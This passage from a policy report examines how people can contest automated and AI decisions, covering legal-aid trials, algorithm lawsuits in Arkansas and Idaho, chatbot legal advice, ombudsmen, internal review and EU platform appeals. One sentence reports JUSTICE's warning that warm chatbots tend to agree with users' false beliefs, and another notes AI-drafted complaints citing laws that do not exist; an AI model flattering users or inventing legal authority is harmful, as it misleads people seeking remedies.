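The two eviction trials compared a lawyer with different alternatives. Tenants in both got an introductory session or meeting, and those already facing a court case got help with their forms. In the Housing Court trial, 85 people were then offered full representation, while the other 99 could use a "lawyer for the day", who negotiated for them at the courthouse but did not argue before the judge. In the District Court trial, 96% of the tenants without an offer got no legal help after the session. A lawyer may therefore add a lot when tenants would otherwise have only an introductory session and help with forms, and much less when they can also get an hour or so of a lawyer's help at the courthouse. But only 56% of the Housing Court tenants who could use the lawyer for the day did, so this explanation is incomplete.

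The offices also chose their clients differently. The District Court office wrote to tenants soon after landlords sued them, and entered into the lottery only cases where it thought a lawyer could change the outcome. The Housing Court office waited for people to call and did not screen for such cases. Greiner and colleagues doubt that screening explains everything, because if even some of the Housing Court cases had been winnable with a lawyer, the two groups should have differed a little. But the trial was too small to settle this. The raw percentages have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit to a minority of tenants.

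The lawyers in the two trials also behaved differently. *Randomized Evaluation*, a set of slides by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy that compares the trials, describes the District Court lawyering as "aggressive, confrontational, scary". The Housing Court lawyers spent about 12.4 hours on each client they represented in full, compared with 1.7 hours for the lawyers for the day, but they mostly sought settlements. They filed fewer than one motion before judgment for every five cases. Court staff there also pressed both sides to settle, and judges rarely had to rule on a disputed point.

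An older trial supports the idea that the effect of legal help depends on where a case is heard. It offered lawyers to young people in two American juvenile courts. In one, the offer cut the share found delinquent from 56% to 40%, but in the other it made no visible difference. The researchers concluded that informal, judge-led procedure in the second court had kept lawyers from asserting their clients' rights.

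None of these trials concerned AI, and the comparison between the two eviction trials is partly guesswork, as Greiner and colleagues admit. They still suggest that lawyers add least where an official collects the evidence and the issues are simple. Disputes over AI scores usually don't meet those conditions, because the deployer holds the records and the person may not understand what went wrong. A designer can either pay for lawyers to get and interpret those records or have the reviewer do it. Where limited help works just as well, it can reach many more people. In the Housing Court trial, the time spent on one fully represented client would have covered seven people receiving limited help.

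### The American ban on class actions

Helping people one at a time becomes impractical when a single system harms thousands. At 12.4 hours each, 10,000 cases would take 124,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 70 lawyers. A class action could instead put the central question to a court once.

Since 1996, Congress has barred organisations funded by the federal Legal Services Corporation from starting or joining class actions, even if a private donor would pay for the case. Greater Boston Legal Services could bring Mary Louis's class action against SafeRent because it had given up this funding. Many poorer areas have no large legal aid office that can afford to do the same.

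Federally funded lawyers can still represent individuals and ask a court to strike down the rule or system that harmed them. This sometimes protects everyone, but the agency can restore benefits to the few clients who sued and then argue that there is nothing left to decide. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court also restricted federal courts' power to issue orders protecting people who are not parties to a case. That makes class actions more important in federal court, and the ban on legal aid offices bringing them more harmful to the people those offices serve.

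### Arkansas: errors in a home-care algorithm

A federally funded office stopped a harmful system in Arkansas. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to set how many hours of home care disabled and older people received under Medicaid. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Nearly half of the roughly 8,000 people on the programme lost hours.

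Legal Aid of Arkansas noticed the pattern because many clients called with the same complaint. Its lawyers sued for a small group of them in state court in January 2017, in a case known as *Ledgerwood*. The lawsuit let the lawyers question the officials and the academic who had designed the method. They learned that the software company had used a version that left out diabetes, and that the system mishandled cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy error alone affected hundreds of people. No client could have found either error from her own assessment, and the nurses could not explain the results.

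The lawyers won on a different point in May 2018, when the judge barred the state from using the algorithm because officials had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. Proving this was much easier than proving that the formula was wrong for each person. Because the ruling was about notice, the order also protected everyone on the programme, including people who had never complained, without a class action.

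The ruling came more than two years after the first cuts. It could stop future cuts, but it couldn't restore the care people had already missed. The state introduced another assessment system in 2019, so beneficiaries and their lawyers had to examine a new method.

### Idaho: a secret budget formula

Idaho used a formula to set personal budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell sharply in 2011, the families asked why, and officials called the formula a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, a charity, sued in January 2012 in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Because the ACLU does not depend on Legal Services Corporation money, it could bring a class action, which came to cover about 4,000 people.

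The court made the state disclose the formula, which was in a spreadsheet. The charity's experts found that the state had discarded about two-thirds of the historical records as incomplete or unreliable before building the formula. The remaining records were not a sound basis for predicting what people needed. In March 2016 a federal judge held that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated the constitutional right to fair procedure. Under a settlement the court approved in January 2017, the state agreed to develop a new method and protect people's budgets in the meantime.

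An early court order restored many people's budgets during the case. Without it, they would have waited about five years for the settlement. A redress route for benefits or care should therefore let a reviewer keep the old level of support in place until the dispute is over. It also needs someone who can see many cases at once, because a fault that is apparent across a hundred reduced budgets looks like an ordinary assessment in a single case.

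### Chatbots as advisers

Most people with a problem will never get help from lawyers like those in Arkansas and Idaho, but they can ask a chatbot. The British legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) reports that 1,428 had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of them (16%) had used a chatbot for help with it.

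JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes people using chatbots to ask about their rights, draft letters, explain legal language and check what their own solicitors had told them. One person asked for a script to use on the phone with a bailiff. Many also wanted reassurance. The 77 people who agreed to share these conversations may not be typical.

About 26% of people aged 18 to 24 with a dispute had asked a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64, and users were more often male and employed. The true gap may be wider, because the researchers recruited through an online panel and probably missed many people who rarely use the internet. So far, chatbots mostly seem to give more help to people who were already getting some. Users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Only 6% of users relied on AI alone, which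 is about 14 people, or 1% of everyone with a dispute.

Chatbot users were less likely to have sought a solicitor's advice (34% against 45%), but this does not show that chatbots replace solicitors. Some people may have turned to AI because they could not afford a lawyer, and younger people may have had smaller disputes. Both percentages look high compared with the Ministry of Justice's survey, probably because people who report a "legal dispute" have more serious problems than people who report any everyday trouble. A forecast should therefore not assume that 16% of people refused by an AI system would consult a chatbot.

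JUSTICE did not test whether the answers were right. In 2024, Stanford researchers found that AI research tools sold to lawyers gave false or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of the researchers' test questions. Those models are now far out of date. In October 2025, the testing firm Vals AI found that ChatGPT and three specialist products scored higher than practising lawyers on a set of American legal research questions, and models have improved since then.

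An AI tool that scores well on questions written by lawyers may still give the public poor advice. A lawyer knows which facts to include, but someone who has lost a benefit may leave out the date of the letter, which determines whether she can still appeal. Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* reports that chatbots' financial advice lacks nuance. JUSTICE warns that chatbots trained to be warm are more likely to agree with a user's false belief, a particular risk when the user wants comfort and legal advice in the same conversation.

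There is also little public evidence about the tools that courts and advice services use. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) mapped 45 AI and data tools in use or development in British civil, family and administrative justice, and found public evaluations of only a small minority. A trial like Greiner's would be more useful than another exam. An appeals body could offer a free AI assistant to a random half of the people it refuses, then compare how many in each half appeal, win or miss the deadline.

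AI could also reduce the cost of expert evidence. A current model could probably have found the missing diabetes rule within minutes if given the Arkansas code and the method the code was supposed to follow. Saving even part of an expert's £10,000 bill could make more claims worth bringing. But the model would have needed the code, and it took a lawsuit to get the state's records and witnesses into court.

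### The load on complaint bodies

If people can write a complaint in minutes with AI, more of them may complain, and they may write more. The European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions, received 3,490 complaints in 2025, a rise of 54%, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). The office attributes the rise partly to AI tools recommending it to people who ask for help. It is also trying to reduce complaints on subjects it cannot deal with.

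Inquiries rose by only 19%, to 492. The reported figures imply that the office received about 1,220 more complaints than in 2024 and opened about 80 more inquiries. Many of the extra complaints may have been misdirected, though a staff shortage could also have limited inquiries. A chatbot that sends someone to the wrong body does not help them get a remedy.

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, estimates from a small early sample that AI contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2026). It says AI can help people who struggle with English or with organising their thoughts. The main difficulty is that some submissions are very long, incoherent or based on laws and past decisions that do not exist, and staff have to check them. It also says that heavy AI use in some types of cases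 has made people less willing to accept an initial assessment, so more of them ask for a final decision.

Some of the worst examples come from paid representatives, who may take up to 30% of any award. They have answered provisional decisions of six to eight pages with documents of about 200 pages containing multiple errors. Similarly, South Africa's financial ombudsman receives AI-drafted complaints of 150 to 200 pages, and the firms use AI to reply, according to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk*.

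Complaints to the British service have nevertheless fallen. City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul* reports 47,300 in the last quarter of 2025, down from 68,400 a year earlier. In April 2025 the service began charging professional representatives £250 for each case after their first ten in a year. The charge probably explains much of the fall. Total complaints alone are therefore a misleading measure of AI's effect, because AI may have encouraged some people to complain while the charge discouraged firms that had been submitting thousands of cases.

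The county courts of England and Wales show the opposite trend. Claims rose by 30%, from 319,242 in the last quarter of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 415,807 in the last quarter of 2025. JUSTICE itself warns that this is only a correlation, because the starting figure was low and the courts were recovering from the pandemic. Large creditors also file many of these claims in bulk, so a rise can mean that more companies are suing consumers.

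Better evidence would be easy to collect. A complaint form could ask how people heard about the service and whether they used AI, and the operator could compare the answers with how long staff spent on each complaint and whether it succeeded. If AI-written complaints take staff twice as long but succeed as often as others, the problem is the form, and the operator could add separate boxes with word limits for the decision, the date, the mistake and the remedy, while letting people attach as much evidence as they like. If AI-written complaints fail far more often, people may need better advice before they apply.

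The Law Society proposes a publicly funded online guide that would direct people to the right part of the justice system. It could give accurate deadlines and screen out complaints meant for another body before anyone spends time on them. It would help few of the people whom chatbots don't reach, so refusal notices also need a phone number answered by a trained adviser. About three-quarters of British financial firms use AI, but the Financial Ombudsman Service receives very few complaints about its use, so the adviser's records of repeated calls about the same unexplained refusal may be the earliest sign that a system has gone wrong.

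## Set up review inside the organisation that made the decision

The first place to take a refusal is usually the organisation that issued it, and laws on AI decisions tend to start there too. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention from the organisation that relied on the automated decision, and Colorado's AI law defines what counts as meaningful human review. An internal reviewer can change the decision within days, which a court can seldom do.

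### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs written authority to overrule the system, which the staff at Mary Louis's building lacked. The reviewer should not be the person who approved the first decision, or work for someone with a target for refusals. In 2017 a freedom of information request revealed that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) judged its reviews of benefit decisions partly by whether staff upheld 80% of the original decisions. The department later dropped the measure.

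The reviewer also needs information that the system did not have. If she sees only the same record and score, the review will not correct a mistake in the record. In 2019 the DWP began contacting people who had asked for a review, to collect more evidence. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) reports that the share of reviews that changed an award rose from 23% in January 2019 to 39% in December. The department had no comparison group, so something else may have contributed. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not let users explain themselves or attach evidence. Platforms can be fined up to 6% of global revenue for such failings, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

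People need enough time to notice a decision and get advice, and the organisation needs a deadline for its reply. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain. People claiming British disability benefits normally have one month to challenge a decision, but the Department for Work and Pensions has no legal deadline for replying. One remedy is to let people take their complaint straight to an outside body if the organisation misses its deadline.

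Someone who has lost an income may not be able to wait even for a prompt review. In *Connor* (2020), the High Court in London considered a sickness benefit that the government would pay during an appeal, but not during the department's own review. The judge held that making these claimants go through the review first unlawfully obstructed their access to a tribunal. Continuing existing support during the dispute, as in Idaho, would avoid this problem. A new applicant has no existing support to continue, so the best substitute is a review that finishes before the job or flat goes to somebody else.

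### One-click appeals on online platforms

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users why they removed a post or suspended an account, and to offer a free electronic complaint system. Platforms may not rely on automation alone to decide complaints. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users contested 165 million decisions through these systems over two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them.

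*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million decisions that the eight largest social platforms entered in an EU database in the second half of 2025. For the same six months, Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome and 17.7 million reversals, across very large platforms of every kind. Even if all those complaints had concerned the eight social platforms, users would have contested about 7% of the decisions, and the platforms would have reversed fewer than 3%.

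These shares are rough because some platforms' own reports give a different number of decisions than the database does. The table divides Maynard's complaint figures by each number.

| Platform, second half of 2025 | Complaints | Decisions in its own report | Decisions in EU database | Share contested | Complaints that led to a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 259 million | 169 million | 6–9% | 46.2% |
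| YouTube | 7.0 million | 79 million | 52 million | 9–14% | 9.6% |
| Snapchat | 0.13 million | 19.8 million | 2.4 million | 0.7–5% | 11.8% |

The shares are probably a little too high because people can also complain when a platform refuses to remove somebody else's post. They are still well above the 0.3% of denied claims that patients appeal in the American insurance marketplace.

The design of the complaint system probably explains much of the difference. The user gets a notice and a reason in an app she already uses, at the moment she cares about the decision. Complaining is free and takes a few seconds, and the platform already holds the disputed post. Nobody seems to have tested which of these features matters most. Some of the volume also comes from sellers, who object because they lose money when a marketplace removes their products. Maynard found that the shopping site SHEIN reversed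 93.5% of contested decisions, and Google Shopping 90.3%.

A complaint form that is easy to use also attracts hopeless complaints. The platforms imposed 1.65 million suspensions for repeatedly making clearly unfounded complaints, and YouTube imposed 1.52 million of them. YouTube also had the lowest reversal rate in the table. It may receive unusually many bad complaints, or it may be rejecting good ones and then penalising people who persist. YouTube decides both whether a complaint is right and whether the person has complained too often, so its figures can't show which explanation is correct. An outside auditor could find out by rechecking a sample of the complaints that led to suspensions.

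The overall reversal rate of 39% excludes Google Search, which received 17.8 million complaints and did not disclose how many succeeded. If it rejected them all, the rate would fall to 28%.

Internal review is also limited by the rules it applies. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law. A reviewer can decide that a post did not break a rule, but will rarely decide that the rule is unfair. Likewise, a lender's reviewer will rarely agree with a borrower that the pass mark is too strict.

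### A compulsory review before the tribunal

Britain's Personal Independence Payment helps people with the extra costs of a long-term illness or disability. Claimants who disagree with a decision must ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for a "mandatory reconsideration" before appealing to an independent tribunal. Officials make these decisions after an assessment by a health professional, so the error rates may not carry over to AI systems, but the pattern of people dropping out between stages is more likely to. The DWP's figures for England and Wales follow decisions made from 2021 to 2025.

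| Stage | First decisions | Reviews of existing awards |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Decisions that led to a reconsideration request | 20% | 12% |
| Reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Reconsiderations followed by an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals that the DWP conceded before the hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Hearings that the claimant won | 65% | 80% |

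For first decisions, these percentages imply that around 60% of reconsiderations that changed nothing, or roughly 350,000 cases, had not led to an appeal by March 2026. Many of those claimants were probably not entitled to more money, and some may still appeal. But if one in five would have won an appeal, about 70,000 people missed out on more money, compared with about 110,000 who won at a hearing.

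The evidence that the extra stage itself makes people give up is indirect, because the statistics do not record why people stopped. Benefit appeals to the tribunal fell steeply after the government introduced the compulsory stage in 2013, but the department was also carrying out fewer medical assessments for another large benefit. A second refusal from the same department could easily make people underestimate their chances, and *Rationing by Inconvenience* found that American patients who underestimated their chances appealed less. The high success rate at hearings doesn't show whether the stage makes people give up, because people with strong cases are more likely to keep going.

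When claimants appealed against reviews of their awards, the DWP conceded 45% of cases before a judge heard them, although it had already reconsidered every one. Some claimants must have sent new evidence with the appeal, but the department still seems to look harder at a decision once a judge is going to see it. The inspector general gives the same explanation for the high reversal rate in Medicare Advantage.

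Internal review has the advantage of being much faster than a tribunal appeal. The median reconsideration of a new claim took 43 days in April 2026, down from 79 three months earlier. Benefits and Work's *More PIP appeals fail as waiting list quadruples in 4 years* reports an average wait of 33 weeks for the tribunal, with 53,000 PIP appeals in the queue. The shorter reconsideration times depend on staffing. A minister said in an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) page that the department had cleared more reconsiderations than it received since October 2025, when it also had more decision-makers.

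Whether a compulsory stage increases reach depends on how many people it helps and how many it loses. Take a group of wrongly refused people who are all willing to complain. Let *m* be the share whose refusal the internal review corrects, *d* the share of the others who continue to the outside body, and *t* the share of those whose refusal that body corrects. Let *d*₀ be the share who would have gone to the outside body if they could have gone there directly. The compulsory stage increases reach if

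*m* + (1 − *m*)*dt* > *d*₀*t*

Suppose *m* is 30%, *d* is 40% and *t* is 80%. With the internal stage, 52% of the group get a remedy. Without it, 64% would get one if 80% went straight to the outside body, so the internal stage lowers the share who get a remedy. If only half went straight there, 40% would get one, so the internal stage raises the share.

The organisation could also forward every refusal it upholds to the outside body automatically, as Medicare Advantage plans must. That makes *d* equal to 1 and raises the share with a remedy to 86%. But the outside body would then decide 70 cases for every 100 people in the group instead of 28, plus the cases of people the organisation was right to refuse. Automatic forwarding therefore suits decisions about income or care better than decisions to delete posts.

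### Uber's reviewers

All these figures depend on somebody actually reviewing the decision. Four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated argued that software had made the decision. Uber told a court in Amsterdam that two employees of its risk team had to agree before it dismissed a driver for fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that the first court accepted the two employees' involvement as human intervention.

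In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that ruling for three of the four drivers. The barrister Turner (2023) quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act". BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that Uber's protocols required staff to consider other facts as well. But Uber did not show how its staff had influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before dismissing him, which made it plausible that a person had been involved.

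The ruling makes it harder for a company to exploit the GDPR's word "solely" by putting a nominal reviewer at the end of an automated process. The court looked at what the reviewers had done and expected Uber to prove it, since the drivers had no way of knowing. An organisation that wants to rely on human review should therefore record what the reviewer looked at, what the affected person said in reply and why the reviewer agreed with the system.

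Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* notes that a further ruling in October 2023 imposed penalties of €584,000 because Uber had not fully complied with the judgment. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over other deactivations between 2018 and 2022, some for suspected fraud and some for low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority, CNIL, gives the reason as a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes this, and told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to a report carried in Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber*. It has appealed, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The 171 drivers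 in France behind the case had complained in 2020. The fine goes to the Dutch state, so it does not replace their lost earnings.

### Experiments on deference to AI advice

A reviewer with real authority may still agree with the system too often. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI tool. Without the tool, or with an unbiased one, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the tool favoured one race, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. In a similar 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions. They were about as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

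Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

People do not always defer to an AI system's output, though. Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues (2023) randomly varied whether a judge in Wisconsin saw a risk score before bail hearings, and found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. One possible explanation, which the trial did not test, is that a judge hears from both sides and has to defend the decision in public, unlike a participant in an online experiment.

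All four studies gave people the system's advice while they were making a first decision. An internal reviewer comes later and has a complaint in front of her, which may make her more sceptical, but she also knows that her employer has already decided. An organisation could test how much the score influences its reviewers by having half of them decide from the complaint and the file before they see it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that designs like this, which make people think before accepting AI advice, reduced agreement with wrong suggestions.

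### Signs of a sham review

A reversal rate near zero is a reason to investigate, but it can also mean that the first decisions were good. A better test is to slip known mistakes into the reviewers' ordinary work. If an auditor adds 100 refusals that are certainly wrong and the reviewers reverse only five, the process fails to correct most clear errors, whatever its published reversal rate. A rate above 90%, such as SHEIN's, suggests that the first decisions are so poor that the organisation should change how it makes them.

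Identical reasons in replies to different complaints are another warning sign. An auditor can read 50 replies and check whether each answers a point from the complaint. The time reviewers spend on each case is also informative. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused through one automated process, although Cigna disputed that account. A jump in reversals once a lawyer, journalist or tribunal becomes involved also suggests that the first review was superficial.

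An organisation's own description of its process is weaker evidence. Trujillo and colleagues found that X labelled nearly all its moderation decisions as not automated, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports, but labelled none of their decisions in the EU database as fully automated.

Satisfaction surveys can also mislead. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) draws on research showing that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when an authority explains itself and hears them out, and concludes that AI systems need an impartial second look, with published timelines and access for reviewers. But a courteous review can also persuade someone to accept a wrong refusal, so an organisation should measure how many mistakes its reviewers correct as well as how satisfied people are with the process.

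### Mistakes that affect other people

Even an honest internal review usually corrects one decision at a time. After a platform restores a wrongly deleted photograph, the system that deleted it may delete the same photograph from another account the next day. The organisation may prefer this, because reversing a single decision satisfies the person most likely to sue, sets no precedent and costs less than rebuilding a model. Galanter would expect a repeat player to behave this way.

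Abiri's proposal includes remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules". A law could support this by requiring the organisation to record the cause of every reversal and the system version involved. When the same cause appeared a few times, the organisation would have to check its other decisions for it and report the result to a regulator. Without such a duty, a reviewer in Arkansas could have restored Tammy Dobbs's hours of care and left the cerebral palsy error in place for everyone else.

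## Choose an outside complaint body

An internal reviewer works for the organisation that made the mistake, so people whose complaints are rejected internally need an independent body. This could be an ombudsman, a tribunal, a regulator or one of the certified bodies that settle disputes between online platforms and their users in the EU. The table compares an example of each.

| Body | Price to the complainant | Speed | Does its decision bind? | Can it demand records? | Can it change the system? |
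|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Financial Ombudsman Service | Free | 77% of cases closed within six months | Yes, on the firm, if the consumer accepts | Yes | No, but it can alert the regulator |
| British Columbia's online tribunal | C$125 in Moffatt's case | 15 months from flight to ruling in Moffatt's case | Yes, on both sides | Yes | No |
| EU data protection authority | Free | Months or years | Yes, on the organisation | Yes | Yes |
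| EU platform dispute body | Free or a nominal fee | Normally 90 days at most | No | No | No |

The data protection authority has the widest powers of the bodies in the table, but it does not have to use them for any particular complainant and cannot award compensation. An ombudsman with binding powers is usually a better choice for someone contesting a single adverse decision.

### The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service

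A customer of a British bank, lender or insurer complains to the firm first. If the firm rejects the complaint, or takes longer than eight weeks, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. A case handler investigates and suggests an outcome, and either side can then ask for a final decision. According to the service's website, that decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it, and she can still sue if she rejects it.

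The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, which may differ from what a court would decide. A borrower whose lender counted someone else's debts as hers gets no legal aid, but she could complain to the ombudsman without a lawyer and without knowing which law the lender broke. The ombudsman can require the firm to produce its records, and a court can punish a refusal as contempt. But the ombudsman generally lets lenders choose their customers, so the borrower is more likely to get a corrected record, a new assessment and some compensation than the loan itself.

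The Financial Ombudsman Service can make a firm pay up to £455,000, or £205,000 if the firm's mistake dates from before April 2019, under the limits it announced for complaints from April 2026. That is far more than a small claims court can award.

The firms pay for the scheme. For 2026/27 the Financial Ombudsman Service set a compulsory levy of £86 million, plus a fee of £680 for each case, whether the firm wins or loses. If a paid representative brings a case and loses, the representative pays £260 and the firm's fee falls to £500. The case fee gives customers with small claims some of the bargaining power they lack in court. A firm facing a £300 complaint from a customer saves £380 by paying her before the case reaches the ombudsman, even if it would have won. This also gives firms a reason to settle some weak complaints.

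The Financial Ombudsman Service is free to use, but each case it resolved cost £1,174 on average, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026). That is more than the £800 claim in the earlier worked example. It had about 2,500 employees and 640 contractors. In that year it received 214,872 new cases, down 30% from the year before, and resolved 224,261. Excluding disputes about commission on car loans, it closed 46% of cases within three months and 77% within six.

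When thousands of people complain about the same practice, their cases can stall, as the car loan complaints did. At the end of the year, 157,990 cases were waiting, and staff could not progress 92,956 of them because of unresolved legal and regulatory questions, mostly about the commission on those loans. Complaints about a scoring model that many lenders share could stall in the same way. The ombudsman normally decides one case at a time, but a dispute over a practice that affects many people may need a court or regulator to settle the main question first.

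The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* reports that consumers won 30% of the complaints decided in 2025/26, down from 34% the year before. The Service's figure for April to June 2026 was 26%, or 30% without a batch of unsuccessful car loan complaints. These rates are much lower than the 65% to 80% that disability benefit claimants achieve at tribunal hearings. But complaining to the ombudsman takes less effort than a hearing, so more people with weak cases probably do it, and the lower rates don't mean that banks make better decisions than the benefits department.

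A bill the government introduced in May 2026 would limit the ombudsman's freedom to decide what is fair. The ombudsman would have to find that a firm had acted fairly if it had met its obligations under the relevant rules of the Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator. The effect on AI disputes would depend on how closely those rules regulate models. A lender can follow general rules on testing and oversight and still use a model that is wrong about a particular borrower. Under the bill, that borrower might lose a complaint she would win today.

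### Who gets as far as the ombudsman

According to the Financial Conduct Authority, British financial firms received around 3.6 million complaints in 2024 and rejected about 1.5 million of them, a little over 40%. If firms still reject about as many, roughly one rejected complaint in seven now goes to the ombudsman. This estimate is rough because some people go to the ombudsman after a firm makes them an offer they consider too low, but the rate is still high for an outside body.

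One likely reason is that a firm must name the ombudsman in the letter that rejects a complaint. *Bridging the Gap*, a March 2024 survey of 2,110 adults by the British consumer organisation Which?, found that 93% of people who had made a financial complaint, the relevant group for a redress route, knew of the ombudsman. Among all adults it was 83%, although half of those aged 18 to 24 had never heard of it. The ombudsman's own polling found only 54% awareness, but it used a different question, which asks people to pick organisations they recognise from a list.

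Some people know about the ombudsman but do not use it. Two-thirds of those in the survey who had complained to a firm without going further said the firm had resolved the problem. Another 9% did not know that the ombudsman could help with their particular issue, and 9% expected too much time or hassle. These percentages come from only 157 people. One of them, a 36-year-old woman, said the firm was so big that she felt she "wouldn't win against them".

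Social class seems to matter more than awareness. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual review 2018/2019*, the latest breakdown of this kind, 37% of surveyed complainants came from professional and managerial households. Only 8% came from the lowest group, mostly people in unskilled work or dependent on benefits, although that group made up about a quarter of the population. Yet 91% of its members had heard of the ombudsman, compared with 94% of professionals. This suggests that making a service free and well known does not guarantee equal use, though poorer people may also have fewer financial products to complain about and be less likely to answer a postal survey.

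More recent figures are less detailed. In 2025/26, consumers, or friends and family acting for them, brought around 82% of cases. Staff recorded 25% of complainants as vulnerable, up from 10% a year earlier, but some of the rise probably reflects better recording, because the organisation had trained its staff to recognise vulnerability between the two years. A new complaint body could avoid this uncertainty by asking every complainant the same few questions about income, disability and education from its first day, and comparing their answers with those of a sample of everyone who received an adverse decision.

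### Ombudsmen that can only recommend

Ombudsmen for public services usually cannot enforce their recommendations. In England, a person whose council used an algorithm to help decide to cut their home care can complain to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates for free and recommends a remedy. Councils carry out more than 99% of its recommendations. Councils answer to local voters and the press, and most of the remedies are modest, such as an apology, a new assessment or a few hundred pounds.

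National governments are freer to refuse, especially when a remedy is expensive. In March 2024 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman recommended that the government pay £1,000 to £2,950 to each woman it had not properly told about a rise in her pension age. The government accepted that it had handled the matter badly, but in December 2024 it declined to pay. Complaints about a government department can also reach this ombudsman only through a member of Parliament, which adds another stage at which people can drop out.

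A recommendation can also miss the main fault in a system. Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaged income data to accuse welfare recipients of owing money. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated it in 2017 and recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients, but did not decide whether the averaging was lawful. The government kept using the method until November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case over its legality. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office during the investigation, even though the office had legal power to demand documents. A new body therefore needs both that power and staff who know which records to ask for.

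### Complaints to data protection authorities

Unlike any ombudsman in the table, a European data protection authority can order an organisation to explain a decision, correct its data or stop using a system on anyone, and it can impose very large fines. It can also act before the people affected have complained. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) describes a Finnish case in which police used Clearview AI's facial recognition software without proper safeguards to look for victims of child sexual abuse. The police reported the breach themselves. The data protection ombudsman, which is Finland's regulator despite its name, ordered them to inform the victims and sought to have the data Clearview held erased.

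Few complaints end in formal action. The privacy group noyb calculated in January 2025 that EU authorities had issued a fine in 1.3% of their cases between 2018 and 2023. The French authority, CNIL, received 17,772 complaints in 2024 and took 331 corrective measures, including 87 sanctions. That is about one measure for every 54 complaints, and some followed inspections that no complaint had prompted.

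These ratios understate how often complaining works. An organisation may hand over a person's data as soon as the authority writes to it, which closes the case without a formal order. One order may also cover hundreds of complaints about the same company. A better measure would be the share of complainants who got the data, correction or new decision they wanted, but the published totals rarely include it.

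The law also gives the authority considerable discretion. The authority must look into a complaint, and the complainant can go to court if it does nothing. But the Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2024 that an authority that finds a breach does not always have to fine the organisation or issue an order. Any fine goes to the state, as it did in the Uber case, where the penalty came six years after the drivers complained. A person who wants compensation has to sue separately, although a finding from the authority would make her case easier to prove.

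A data protection complaint therefore works best for getting evidence and for stopping a harmful system. Someone who needs a loan or a flat this month should use another route at the same time if she has one.

### The EU's dispute bodies for online platforms

Since 2024 the EU has been running the closest thing to a live trial of an outside complaint body for automated decisions. Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account, or leave up something they reported. National regulators certify private organisations to hear these disputes, and the user picks one. By early 2026 regulators had certified nine in eight countries, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Some of the writers work for one of these bodies, User Rights in Berlin, and the others work for a firm that sells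 services to platforms.

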